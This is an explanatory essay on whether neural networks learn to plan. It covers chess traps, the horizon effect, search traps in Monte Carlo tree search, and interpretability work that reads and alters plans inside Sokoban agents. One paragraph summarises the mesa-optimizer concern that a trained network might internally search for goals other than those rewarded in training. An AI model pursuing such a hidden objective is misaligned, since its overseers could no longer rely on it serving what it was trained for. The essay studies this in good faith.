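# Traps, Dead Ends and Adversarial Exploits as Tests of Whether a Neural Network Plans

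## What a trap is and what it is meant to test

In games, puzzles and other multi-move problems, a trap is a position where the move with the best immediate result leads to a worse final result than another available move. For example, a chess player might take an undefended knight and be checkmated two moves later. Researchers now use traps to study neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. So nobody can tell from the code whether a network that plays good chess works out what will happen next or only recognises positions where a certain move tends to be good. A trap seems to distinguish between these two possibilities, because the move that looks good is not the one that turns out well.

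Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, ask whether a network uses look-ahead or a large collection of heuristics. A heuristic is a rule that judges a position from its present features and is usually right. Their example is the knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks often pay off, so a network could learn to play them from the geometry alone, without considering the moves that follow. Look-ahead means using the consequences of future moves, along at least one line of play, to choose the present move. Search is look-ahead that compares several lines.

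Computer chess has relied on search from the start. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the classic design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. In this design, a search function runs through possible continuations, and an evaluation function gives a position a numerical score. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same two parts. In such programs, the search is written in code that anyone with access can read. Learned search would develop inside a network through training, without anyone having programmed it.

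### A tree with two moves

Suppose a player has two moves. Move A gains 3 points at once, but the player loses 9 points to the opponent's reply. Move B gives up 1 point and gains 5 later.

| Move | At once | Afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −9 | −6 |
| B | −1 | +5 | +4 |

A greedy agent picks the move with the best immediate score, without working out what follows. It compares +3 with −1, plays A, and ends up 6 points down. A planner that looks two steps ahead adds the later score to the immediate one, compares −6 with +4, and plays B. (In a real game the opponent would have several replies, and the planner would have to reckon with the one that hurts it most. The standard procedure for this is called minimax.)

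This planner searches, since it works out both lines. A player could instead follow only A, find the loss of 9, and play B without examining it. That player would look ahead without searching and, on this tree, choose the same move.

Now give the greedy agent different numbers to be greedy about. In place of the immediate score of each move, supply its exact long-run value, which is the immediate score plus everything that follows under best play:

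Q(A) = 3 − 9 = −6

Q(B) = −1 + 5 = +4

The agent still only picks the larger of two numbers, and it now picks B without looking ahead. The numbers already reflect the consequences of the later moves, and any look-ahead that went into them took place before the agent faced the choice. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, often produces estimates of this kind, so passing a trap does not by itself prove planning.

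Most games of interest have too many positions to compute the exact value of each one. Backgammon has about 10²⁰, and computing all their values would take a fast computer thousands of years. A network therefore has to estimate values, and its estimate for a new position depends on what that position shares with others. These estimates are heuristics that are right most of the time but wrong for some positions, which a tester wants to find.

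One way to test for planning is to keep the immediate scores the same but change the loss of 9 after move A to a gain of 2. Move A now totals +5 against B's +4, so the planner switches to A. An agent that reuses the old values, −6 and +4, because the two positions look alike stays with B and scores one point less. However, if training covered both positions, the agent could have learned the correct values for each and chosen correctly without planning. A pair of near-identical positions is therefore a sharper test than a single trap only when the training games are unlikely to have supplied the answer.

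Falling into a trap is also ambiguous evidence, because a network that plans can still fall into one. A planner that looks two steps ahead misses a refutation at step three, an error known as the horizon effect. A planner that wrongly predicts the results of its moves can choose a bad one. A network might also find the right move and then discard it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, report chess positions in which a network's middle layers favour the winning move but its final output is a different move.

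*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no algorithm; the person who designed it did the searching. The greedy agent with exact values is not an optimizer under this definition either. The paper calls a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer, and treats such networks as a safety concern because they might search for something other than what their training rewarded.

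Under that definition, behaviour can never be conclusive evidence, though it may still be informative. Hubinger and colleagues expect that when conditions differ from those of training, a system that computes its actions from an objective will keep serving that objective more reliably than one whose actions merely happened to fit it. Unfamiliar traps are one way to create such conditions.

### Policy, value and tree search

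Much of the evidence comes from networks that play chess or Go, and many of these follow the pattern of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero's network takes a position s and returns two things:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is a single number that estimates the result, from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). The part of the network that proposes moves is called the policy network, and the part that estimates the result is called the value network. In AlphaZero the two share most of their layers, so papers often call them the policy head and the value head.

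A separate program, Monte Carlo tree search, uses the network to choose moves. It starts from the current position and follows moves down a tree of continuations. At each step it favors moves to which the policy network gives a high probability, moves with a good average value so far, and moves it has seldom tried. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, it calls the network for p and v. It then passes v back up the path, updates the average value and visit count of each move on it, and starts again from the current position. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, repeated this cycle 1,600 times per move and then chose the most-visited move. The number of positions that the search examines before each move is its number of visits.

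The two-move tree can show what visits do. Suppose the policy network prefers A and the value network is crude and counts only the points won so far.

- Visit 1 goes to A and returns +3.
- Visit 2 goes through A to the opponent's reply and returns −6, which brings A's average down to −1.5.
- Visit 3 tries B and returns −1.
- Visit 4 follows B one move further and returns +4, which lifts B's average to +1.5.

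From then on B has the better average and gets most of the visits. A program that stops after two visits plays A and falls into the trap, but one that continues for a few more plays B. The outcome also depends on the policy network. If the network had given B almost no probability, the search would have visited A many more times before trying B.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, choosing moves for both sides by this search. For each position in those games the training procedure compares the network's output with two targets: z, the final result of the game, and π, the distribution over moves that the search arrived at through its visit counts. It then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

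l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² grows with the error in the predicted result. The term −π · log p grows as the network's move probabilities depart from those of the search, and c‖θ‖² discourages large parameters. If the search gave 10% of its visits to A and 90% to B, the middle term is about 1.47 for a network that assigns them 80% and 20%. It is about 0.33, the lowest value possible, for a network that matches the search. The improved network guides the next round of games, whose searches supply new targets.

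Training therefore pushes the network to give, in a single pass from input to output, the answer that a search needed many visits to find. The network could do this by learning which patterns tend to go with which answers, by doing some look-ahead within its own layers, or by a mixture of the two. The formula does not refer to the method, so two networks with the same outputs get the same score for accuracy however they arrive at them.

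Testing whether a network plans requires separating it from the search around it. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) treats AlphaZero as two components, a network and a tree search that calls it repeatedly. The full program plans by construction, so no trap is needed to show that. The open question is whether the network also plans on its own. Jenner and colleagues therefore removed the external search from Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero, and studied the policy network alone. With one pass per position, it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Much of the playing strength thus remains without external search, as one would expect whether the network had learned to plan or had learned very good heuristics.

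A program that combines a network with search may fall into a trap because the search made too few visits or because the network wrongly evaluated the positions it was given. If the network avoids the trap when run without search, external search cannot be the reason.

### Looking inside the network

Behaviour alone does not show what method produced it, so researchers also examine a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute between input and output. They often use three techniques.

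In activation patching, the experimenter overwrites some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on another input, and observes how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Jenner and colleagues use pairs of chess positions that differ in one small detail, such as an added or missing piece, and copy the activations for a single square from one run to the other. If the probability of the best move then falls sharply, the output depended on information stored at that square.

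Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of swapping it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) gives two common forms, setting the activations to zero and replacing them with their average over a dataset. A large change in the output means that the network was relying on the component, but no change may mean only that other components compensated for its removal.

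A probe is a small model trained to read a fact from a network's activations, such as the square where a piece will land two moves later. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, so Cirillo and colleagues treat probe results as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions. Experimenters may also train the same probe on a network with random parameters to check that the probe is not solving the problem by itself.

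The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says patching allows "definitive causal claims". This is fair for the claim that an output depends on a certain component, but too strong for the claim that the component represents a future move, because an output can depend just as much on a pattern detector as on a step in a calculation. The choice of the second input therefore matters. Jenner and colleagues picked changes that greatly altered their network's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, reasoning that look-ahead would pick up such details but shallow heuristics would mostly miss them.

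### Which errors would differ

Traps can help show whether a network plans only if a planning network and one made of heuristics would succeed and fail on different ones. Familiar, shallow traps are of little use, since both should avoid them. A planning network should cope with a short trap even when the position looks strange, and should make more errors when the refutation is more moves away. The errors of a network made of heuristics should depend less on the length of the calculation than on how closely the position resembles its training data. It may handle a very long sequence of a well-known type but blunder when the refutation is one move away, because the position has the features of a safe one.

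A real network may plan in some positions and not in others. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they point out that human players judge many positions without calculating when there are no tactical complications. A network may plan in a sharp attack but rely on pattern recognition in a quiet endgame, so a result from one kind of trap doesn't necessarily apply to another.

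## How programs that certainly search still fall into traps

Older chess programs are a good baseline for a planner's errors because programmers wrote their search by hand. Such a program searches a fixed number of half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's move) and scores the positions it reaches. Anything that happens after the last half-move has no influence on its choice, which causes the horizon effect. Hans Berliner's *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) named the effect.

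### A bishop that cannot be saved

Suppose White's bishop, worth 3 points, cannot escape, and Black will capture it on the fourth half-move. White can delay this by pushing a pawn that Black has to take. White loses the pawn, worth 1 point, and Black captures the bishop on the sixth half-move instead.

| White's first move | Score after four half-moves | Score after six half-moves |
|---|---|---|
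| Quiet move | −3 | −3 |
| Pawn sacrifice | −1 | −4 |

A program that searches four half-moves scores the quiet move at −3 and the pawn sacrifice at −1, so it gives up the pawn. On its next turn the loss of the bishop is again within its search depth, and White ends up at −4 instead of −3. A program that searches six scores the same moves at −3 and −4, so it plays the quiet move. The two programs differ only in search depth.

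Six half-moves are enough here because White has only one pawn to sacrifice. A deeper search can still make the same kind of error in a longer line. If White could sacrifice a second pawn and delay the capture to the eighth half-move, the deeper program would score that line at −2, prefer it to −3, and finish at −5.

Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), works through a real position with a search of three half-moves. A black pawn attacks White's bishop, and if the bishop retreats, another pawn advances and traps it. The program finds a pawn push in the centre that attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight. If Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats and the search ends before the trapping move. White therefore loses a pawn without saving the bishop, and on the next turn would probably give up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss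 again. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

An opponent who knew about the effect could exploit it. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), first published in German in 1983, describes an endgame in which White can capture a knight but then loses to Black's pawns. Playing White against a popular chess computer of the time, set to a low level, Friedel left the knight alone and moved his king away. The computer could have ignored the threat to the knight and won. Instead it gave up two pawns, one after the other, to push the capture beyond its horizon, and the game was then a draw. The king move made no sense against a good player, but it worked here because the computer searched only to a limited depth.

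The horizon can also make a program take an advantage too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn that is about to become a queen, and two preparatory bishop moves would make the promotion unstoppable. A search of three half-moves is too short to reach the new queen by that route, but it finds that pushing the pawn at once forces Black to give up a knight for it. The program therefore takes the knight and is left with a much harder win. Berliner calls this the positive horizon effect, and he calls the loss of the doomed bishop an example of the negative horizon effect.

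### Quiescence search

A fixed-depth search fails most obviously when it stops halfway through an exchange. Suppose a program that looks one half-move ahead is a rook (5 points) behind, and its queen can capture a rook that another piece defends. The capture would level the material, so the program plays it and then loses its queen (9 points) to the recapture.

Quiescence search is the standard remedy. When the main search reaches its depth limit, the program plays out the available captures, with each side free to stop when capturing no longer helps, and then scores the resulting quiet position. In the example, the search then includes the recapture, the score drops from 0 to −9, and the program leaves the rook alone. The extension adds fairly little computation, since most legal moves in a typical position are not captures.

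A quiescence search limited to captures misses the threat to Berliner's bishop because the move that traps it is an ordinary pawn advance, so the bishop appears safe. As a further safeguard, Richard Greenblatt's 1967 chess program extended the best line by another two half-moves to check that it still looked good. According to Berliner, this exposed threats that took one move to carry out but not those that took two or more.

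Berliner's own program, CAPS-II, chose moves by the same rules at every depth and used chess concepts to limit the number of lines it searched. It regularly searched ten half-moves deep, while the best programs of the day reached about five. It solved some problems with long solutions but failed on others that a shallow exhaustive search would have solved. A selective search can therefore find a long refutation and still miss a short one.

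### Search traps and soft traps

The same weakness appears in UCT, short for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that uses no policy network. At each position s in its tree, UCT follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(ln n(s) / n(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average result of the visits to position s that chose move a, n(s) is the number of visits to s, and n(s, a) is the number of those visits that chose a. The second term is a bonus for moves the search has seldom tried, and the constant c sets its size. Basic UCT estimates the value of a new position with a playout, in which both sides make random moves until the game ends.

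In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) asked why UCT did so well at Go and so badly at chess. Their answer relies on the concept of a search trap. If a move gives the opponent a forced win in k half-moves, the position after that move is a level-k search trap. In a level-3 trap, for example, the opponent has a move after which, whatever the reply, a second move wins. A minimax search that considers every legal move finds a level-k trap if it looks k + 1 half-moves ahead. The losing move doesn't have to look attractive, so the definition covers plain blunders as well as tempting mistakes.

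To find out how common such positions are, they looked for traps up to level 5 in 200 grandmaster games after 15, 31, 47 and 63 half-moves. After 47 half-moves, about 12% of the positions had one. They expected almost no traps in Go, because the winner depends on territory over the whole board and a game is very unlikely to end abruptly along one line of play.

They then let UCT examine as many positions as minimax needed to find the trap. The table gives UCT's estimates for one chess position at each level, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The correct value of the trap move is −1 in every row.

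| Trap | UCT's best move | Minimax's best move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

UCT ranks the trap move last of the three each time, but at level 7 its estimate for that move, a forced loss, is only 0.007 below its estimate for the top-ranked move. More visits did not solve the problem. Ramanujan and colleagues also started UCT inside the trap, so that every visit went through it, and allowed it ten times minimax's search effort. The estimate for the level-3 trap fell quickly to −1. For the level-5 and level-7 traps it generally stayed above −0.15, although some runs on the level-7 trap found the forced win. In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time on positions more than five half-moves deep, beyond the point where the game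 should have been over.

Averaging explains much of this. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies, of which one wins by force and 29 leave the game level. Minimax scores the position by the opponent's best reply, which gives −1. An average over one visit to each reply gives −1/30, or about −0.03. The UCT formula gradually sends more visits to the strongest reply, so with unlimited time the average approaches −1. But in a level-5 trap, the winning reply only wins if the opponent also plays the right second and third moves. Until the search finds those moves, the reply's score stays close to those of the other 29, and it gets few extra visits.

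Averages also recover slowly. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, calculate how many further visits, all of them wins, it takes to raise an average of v over n visits to a target τ:

n (τ − v) / (1 − τ)

After 1,000 visits with an average of 0, UCT needs another 2,333 wins in a row to raise that average to 0.7. The effect of a bad start was measured in artificial games 20 half-moves deep with two moves at each turn. The left-hand first move won with correct play, while the right-hand one had the better average payoff but lost to a hidden refutation. When the first samples favoured the losing move, UCT took about 148 iterations to settle on a win if the refutation was shallow, and about 3,800 if it was deep.

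Most bad moves in chess lose material or position, not the whole game, so the same paper defines a soft trap to cover them. A move leads into a soft trap of level k if the opponent then has a k-move strategy that reaches a position scoring better for the opponent by at least a set margin. Positions were counted as soft traps if searches of two and eight half-moves gave significantly different values for the best move. At least one such position was found in 26 of 50 complete grandmaster games. In one example, Black's king is in check. The shallow search moves the king into the corner, and White then advances a pawn and traps a rook. The deeper search blocks the check with a pawn, which prevents this.

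Ramanujan and colleagues tested whether UCT's weakness in chess came from its random playouts, which are a crude way of judging a position, or from the search itself. They replaced the playouts with GNU Chess's evaluation function. Even with 50,000 iterations per move, UCT was only about as strong as a minimax search of two half-moves with the same evaluation. Yet when neither program had any chess knowledge, UCT scored 94% against minimax at four half-moves and 96% at six, for roughly equal effort. UCT is therefore a capable search method with a specific weakness in games where one exact reply can decide the game.

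### The deceptive binary tree

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a single-player problem in which this weakness is extreme. At each of D steps, the player either continues or leaves. Leaving at the first step gives a reward of (D − 1)/D, and each later exit gives 1/D less. Continuing all D times gives the highest reward, 1. With D = 5, the exits give 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and continuing all five times gives 1. Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues (2021), in *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs*, call problems of this type deceptive binary trees.

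Assume that UCT tries leaving before continuing whenever it reaches a new position. The search then begins as follows.

- The first visit leaves at once and returns 0.8.
- The second visit continues once, leaves, and returns 0.6. Continuing now looks worse than leaving, so most of the next visits leave at once.
- The bonus for neglected moves eventually sends another visit down the path. It continues twice, leaves, and returns 0.4, so the average for continuing falls to 0.5.

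Each step towards the best reward thus makes the path to it look worse. The delay also compounds, because the search visits a position deep in the tree only when it chooses the move leading there at every earlier position.

The mathematics follows from the visit that first reaches the end. Let n_d be the number of visits to the position after d continuations. On this visit, continuing must have won the comparison at every step, although its average was at least 1/D lower than that of leaving. The bonus must have made up the difference:

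√(2 ln n_{d−1} / n_d) ≥ 1/D, and therefore n_{d−1} ≥ exp(n_d / 2D²)

Once the counts are large enough for this growth to apply, the number of visits needed at each position is exponential in the number needed at the next. The number needed at the start is therefore an exponential of an exponential, and so on, with the number of nested exponentials growing with D.

*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof and extends the argument to the search used in AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The growth for that search is slower but still doubly exponential. For depth D = 20 and a typical exploration constant, the paper's formula gives at least 2²⁵⁶ visits, or about 10⁷⁷. (The paper prints 2²⁰⁴⁸, apparently from using natural logarithms where the formula has base 2.) Exhaustively searching a complete binary tree of that depth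 would take about a million steps.

These are worst cases, and they assume that the policy network gives both moves the same probability. A network that had learned to favour continuing would shorten the search. The bound also fails for a program that never revisits a finished ending, as Orseau and Munos point out. Still, even in this example, with no deep tactics and no opponent, a program that certainly searches may keep choosing the wrong first move for longer than anyone could run it.

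### When more search makes the choice worse

Coquelin and Munos conclude that UCT explores too little, and they propose, among other remedies, a larger bonus for neglected branches. However, too much exploration can cause lookahead pathology, in which a program chooses worse moves the more it searches. Researchers first found this around 1980, when deeper minimax searches did worse than shallow ones in certain artificial games. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) investigates whether the pathology also affects UCT.

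The study used artificial two-player games in which every position is a win or a loss under best play. If the player to move can win, at least one move keeps the win, and each other move loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. At γ = 0 no move gives up a win, and at γ = 1 every winning position has exactly one winning move. The study generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT on them with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations.

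At γ = 1, more search made UCT's decisions worse with every exploration constant, number of moves and evaluation method tested. At γ = 0.9, the effect was clearest when there were many moves and exploration was nearly uniform, and at γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax had the same problem, particularly at γ = 0.7 and above.

Their formulas for the share of winning positions show how this can happen. Take γ = 1 and two moves per turn, and compare the positions below the winning first move with those below the losing one. Immediately after the first move, 100% and 0% are wins for the player. One half-move later the shares are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, and the gap keeps halving. By the sixth half-move they are about 69% and 66%. The two moves' averages are therefore well apart in a small tree, but a large, evenly spread tree consists mostly of deep positions, where the averages are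 nearly equal, so UCT ends up close to guessing even if it evaluates every position perfectly. Their proof of this for γ = 1 requires an exploration constant of about 330 for 100 visits, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues used 0.4 in chess. The experiments found the effect at much lower values.

It is less clear how much this matters in real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan used the chess engine Stockfish to judge chess positions, and estimated that 40% to 50% of those they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. But their model holds the critical rate constant, while in chess it varies from position to position. They also did not show that UCT gets worse with more search in chess, and they found few signs of this effect in an older family of artificial games.

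### Proven losses and better playouts

Programmers have found ways to fix much of the trouble with shallow traps. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (Lanctot, Winands and colleagues, 2014) used an existing addition, MCTS-Solver, in all its programs. When the search reaches the end of a game, MCTS-Solver records a proven win or loss and passes it up the tree by the rules of minimax, which adds negligible computation. If one of the 30 replies in the earlier example is a proven win for the opponent, the position counts as lost, whatever the other 29 average. But the search still has to reach the end of the game along the relevant lines, and a soft trap may not involve an ending.

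For positions without a proven result, Lanctot and colleagues keep two numbers for each move, the usual average and a minimax value based on an evaluation function, and combine them:

(1 − α) × average + α × minimax value

With α = 0.4, an average of −0.03 and a minimax value of −1 give about −0.42, which is low enough to steer the search away. In Breakthrough, a race across a chessboard that is known for its traps, a program using the combined value won 82.3% of its games against the same program without it. Playouts that took immediate wins, blocked immediate losses and favoured capturing undefended pieces also helped, and a version using them beat one with random playouts 94.3% of the time. In chess, Ramanujan and colleagues had found that playouts between two players who each searched two half-moves could reveal a soft trap that a single search of two half-moves missed.

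Longer forced lines remained difficult even for much stronger programs. *Similarity Measures based on Local Game Trees* (Evans and Turrini, 2019) cites the sixth game of the 2018 world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana, where Stockfish, running on a supercomputer, found a 30-move forced win for Black that AlphaZero missed. AlphaZero is built to search, so failing a trap test doesn't by itself show that a system doesn't search. Repeating the test with more search helps identify a horizon error, which should disappear once the search is deep enough. But if the error remains, the program may still be searching, since UCT missed level-5 traps even with ten times the effort that minimax needed.

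## Sokoban: puzzles where one wrong push cannot be undone

Sokoban, unlike chess, has no opponent, but players can trap themselves. The player walks around a grid of walls and floor and has to push every box onto a target square. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so some pushes are irreversible. A deadlock is a position from which no sequence of moves solves the level. The simplest deadlock is a box in a corner that isn't a target, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. Other deadlocks are harder to foresee because the box that causes them may be on a target.

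### A level with a tempting first push

In the level below, # is a wall, P is the player, A and B are boxes, and each x is a target.

```
########
#  #####
#  #####
#PAx Bx#
#  #####
########
```

The player stands right behind A, which is next to a target. A greedy agent pushes A to the right and has one box in place after one move. But A now plugs the corridor. The player can only push it further in, where it stops against B, so B never reaches its target. To solve the level, the player has to walk round and push A up, enter the corridor, push B onto the far target, come back, and then push A down and to the right. This takes 17 moves. (Pushing A down at the start would leave it in a corner.)

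Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained agents with a reward of +1 for each box placed on a target, −1 for each box taken off one, +10 for completing the level and −0.1 for each move. Each test ended after 120 moves. With these rewards, the greedy push earns +0.9 at once, but the best possible total for the level is then −11. The solution loses 0.1 on each of its first five moves and finishes at +10.3.

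A longer corridor makes the trap deeper by moving the second box further away, but the entrance looks the same and the tempting push earns the same immediate reward.

### An agent trained without a planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent could learn to cope with such levels without a built-in planner. Their agent, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), learns by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

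DRC is a recurrent network, so it carries a memory from one move to the next. The memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Each layer updates a square's numbers using its current numbers and those of its immediate neighbours. A separate connection sends averages and maximum values from the whole board to every square. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run through the three layers is called a tick.

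The training set contained 900,000 computer-generated levels, each with four boxes and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels of the same kind. I2A, an agent built to simulate future moves, solved 84%. A large ResNet, which has no memory from one move to the next, solved 96%, so an agent can solve most of these levels without continuing a computation from move to move.

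Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to generalise to new situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time. To test the effect of more time, they made the agent's actions have no effect for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so it kept seeing the same position while its memory updated. These steps, which later papers call thinking steps, raised the DRC networks' success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network showed no such gain.

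A network without memory would give the same output the tenth time it processed a position as the first. The gain therefore shows that DRC's computation is sometimes unfinished when the agent has to move, though not what is being computed. The medium set contains levels that a smaller DRC, with its memory wiped before every move, failed to solve in ten attempts. This favours levels where work carried over from earlier steps should help, so the 5% is not an estimate of how often extra time is needed in Sokoban generally.

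### Pacing in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a similar gain, 4.7% with six thinking steps. The benefit was larger on levels with long solutions. On levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not with none, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had no extra time, and avoided this mistake when it did. So extra computation reduces the greedy error that the small level above illustrates, as well as making the agent generally better at Sokoban.

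The agent also sometimes gave itself extra time by walking in a loop and returning to the same square without touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five moves. They suspected that training had reinforced this behavior because it delayed irreversible pushes until the network had computed more of its plan.

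If that is right, thinking steps should replace the loops, and they mostly did. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another experiment, the researchers stopped the agent just before it began a loop of N moves and gave it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of the levels, it then took the same route as before for 30 moves or more, about the length of a typical solution.

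They also retrained the agent with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the retrained agents stood still, but the total number of steps spent looping or standing still stayed roughly constant.

The network's internal state supported the same conclusion. A probe read the planned box moves from the network's memory, and the researchers compared them with the moves the agent later made, using the F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. The score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at matching moments outside cycles. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 points outside them. The agent therefore tended to move in cycles when its plan was poor, although some cycles were probably accidental.

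### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) wanted evidence of planning that did not depend on behaviour alone. They counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

They trained probes on a DRC(3,3) agent to answer two questions about each square of the board:

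- From which direction, if any, will the agent next step onto this square?
- In which direction, if any, will the agent next push a box off it?

Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board directly, so most of their success came from the network's computation. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

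The routes grew over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several growing at once. Some changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating them. In one level, the first route took a box down into a corridor, where the box would have blocked the player from reaching another box and its target. A longer route replaced this one within a few ticks.

Such examples show what the network can do but not how often it does it. In five levels, the researchers removed a wall partway through, which opened a shorter route. The network's plan switched to the shortcut in three levels but did not change in the other two. A program that searched afresh at every move would have found the shortcut in all five. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them.

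To find out whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers altered the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route from the agent to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route from a box to its target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the agent's memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to its memory of the first square of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with the result for random patterns of similar size in brackets.

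| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long path | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Box takes the long route | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random patterns' success varied widely from run to run, but the trained patterns did better in every column. The memory therefore contains a plan that the agent follows, even when somebody else wrote a worse one into it.

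Taufeeque and colleagues found a limit to this when they used a similar method on difficult standard levels. Their intervention changed a box's direction as intended only 49.3% of the time. It seemed to work only when the new push did not lead to an obvious deadlock, such as a box stuck against a wall. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. The network evidently has some protection against simple deadlocks that a planted move does not override. This could be a calculation or just a learned rule about walls.

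### The corridor experiment

In an appendix, Bush and colleagues describe handmade levels that work like the small one above. A corridor has a single entrance with a target on it. One box is next to that target, and another box and target are at the far end. The agent starts beside the first box. If it pushes this box straight onto the target, it can never reach the second box. The researchers made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and gave the agent between zero and five thinking steps.

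They reasoned that a planning agent would have to trace its path back from the far end to the entrance before it could tell that the push was a mistake. This should take longer in a longer corridor. The results fitted the prediction:

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

(The results paragraph of the paper gives the second length as 4, but the description of the levels gives it as 6.)

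The agent needed about one more thinking step, or three ticks, for every four squares added to the corridor. In the illustrated levels with corridors of length 14, probes showed that the agent first planned to walk straight into the nearby box and push it onto the target. Over the following ticks, the planned path grew backwards from the far box. When the path reached the entrance, the agent changed its plan and intended to push the first box out of the way. It failed all of these levels without thinking steps and solved all of them with five.

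A second set of 200 levels, called Cutoff levels, had the same structure, but the agent started one square further from the first box. The agent solved none of them without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. This time the researchers also tried to supply the result of the extra computation themselves, by writing into the entrance square the pattern for an agent stepping into the corridor, as though the path had already grown back that far. The agent could then solve levels that it otherwise failed, without any thinking steps.

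Writing in the correct push for the first box also worked, but not at the same layers. The path pattern was highly successful at the second layer, where the push pattern did no better than random patterns. At the third layer, the push pattern was more successful than the path pattern. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network checks for conflicts between plans at the second layer or between the second and third.

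### How the routes grow

Probes can show that a route is growing, but not what makes it grow. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain much of this growth by examining the network's parameters. The network's memory has 96 channels, each of which stores one number per square. They found that 59 of these channels represent planned movement. In a channel for "box moves right", for instance, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. When they stopped these 59 channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen movement channels.

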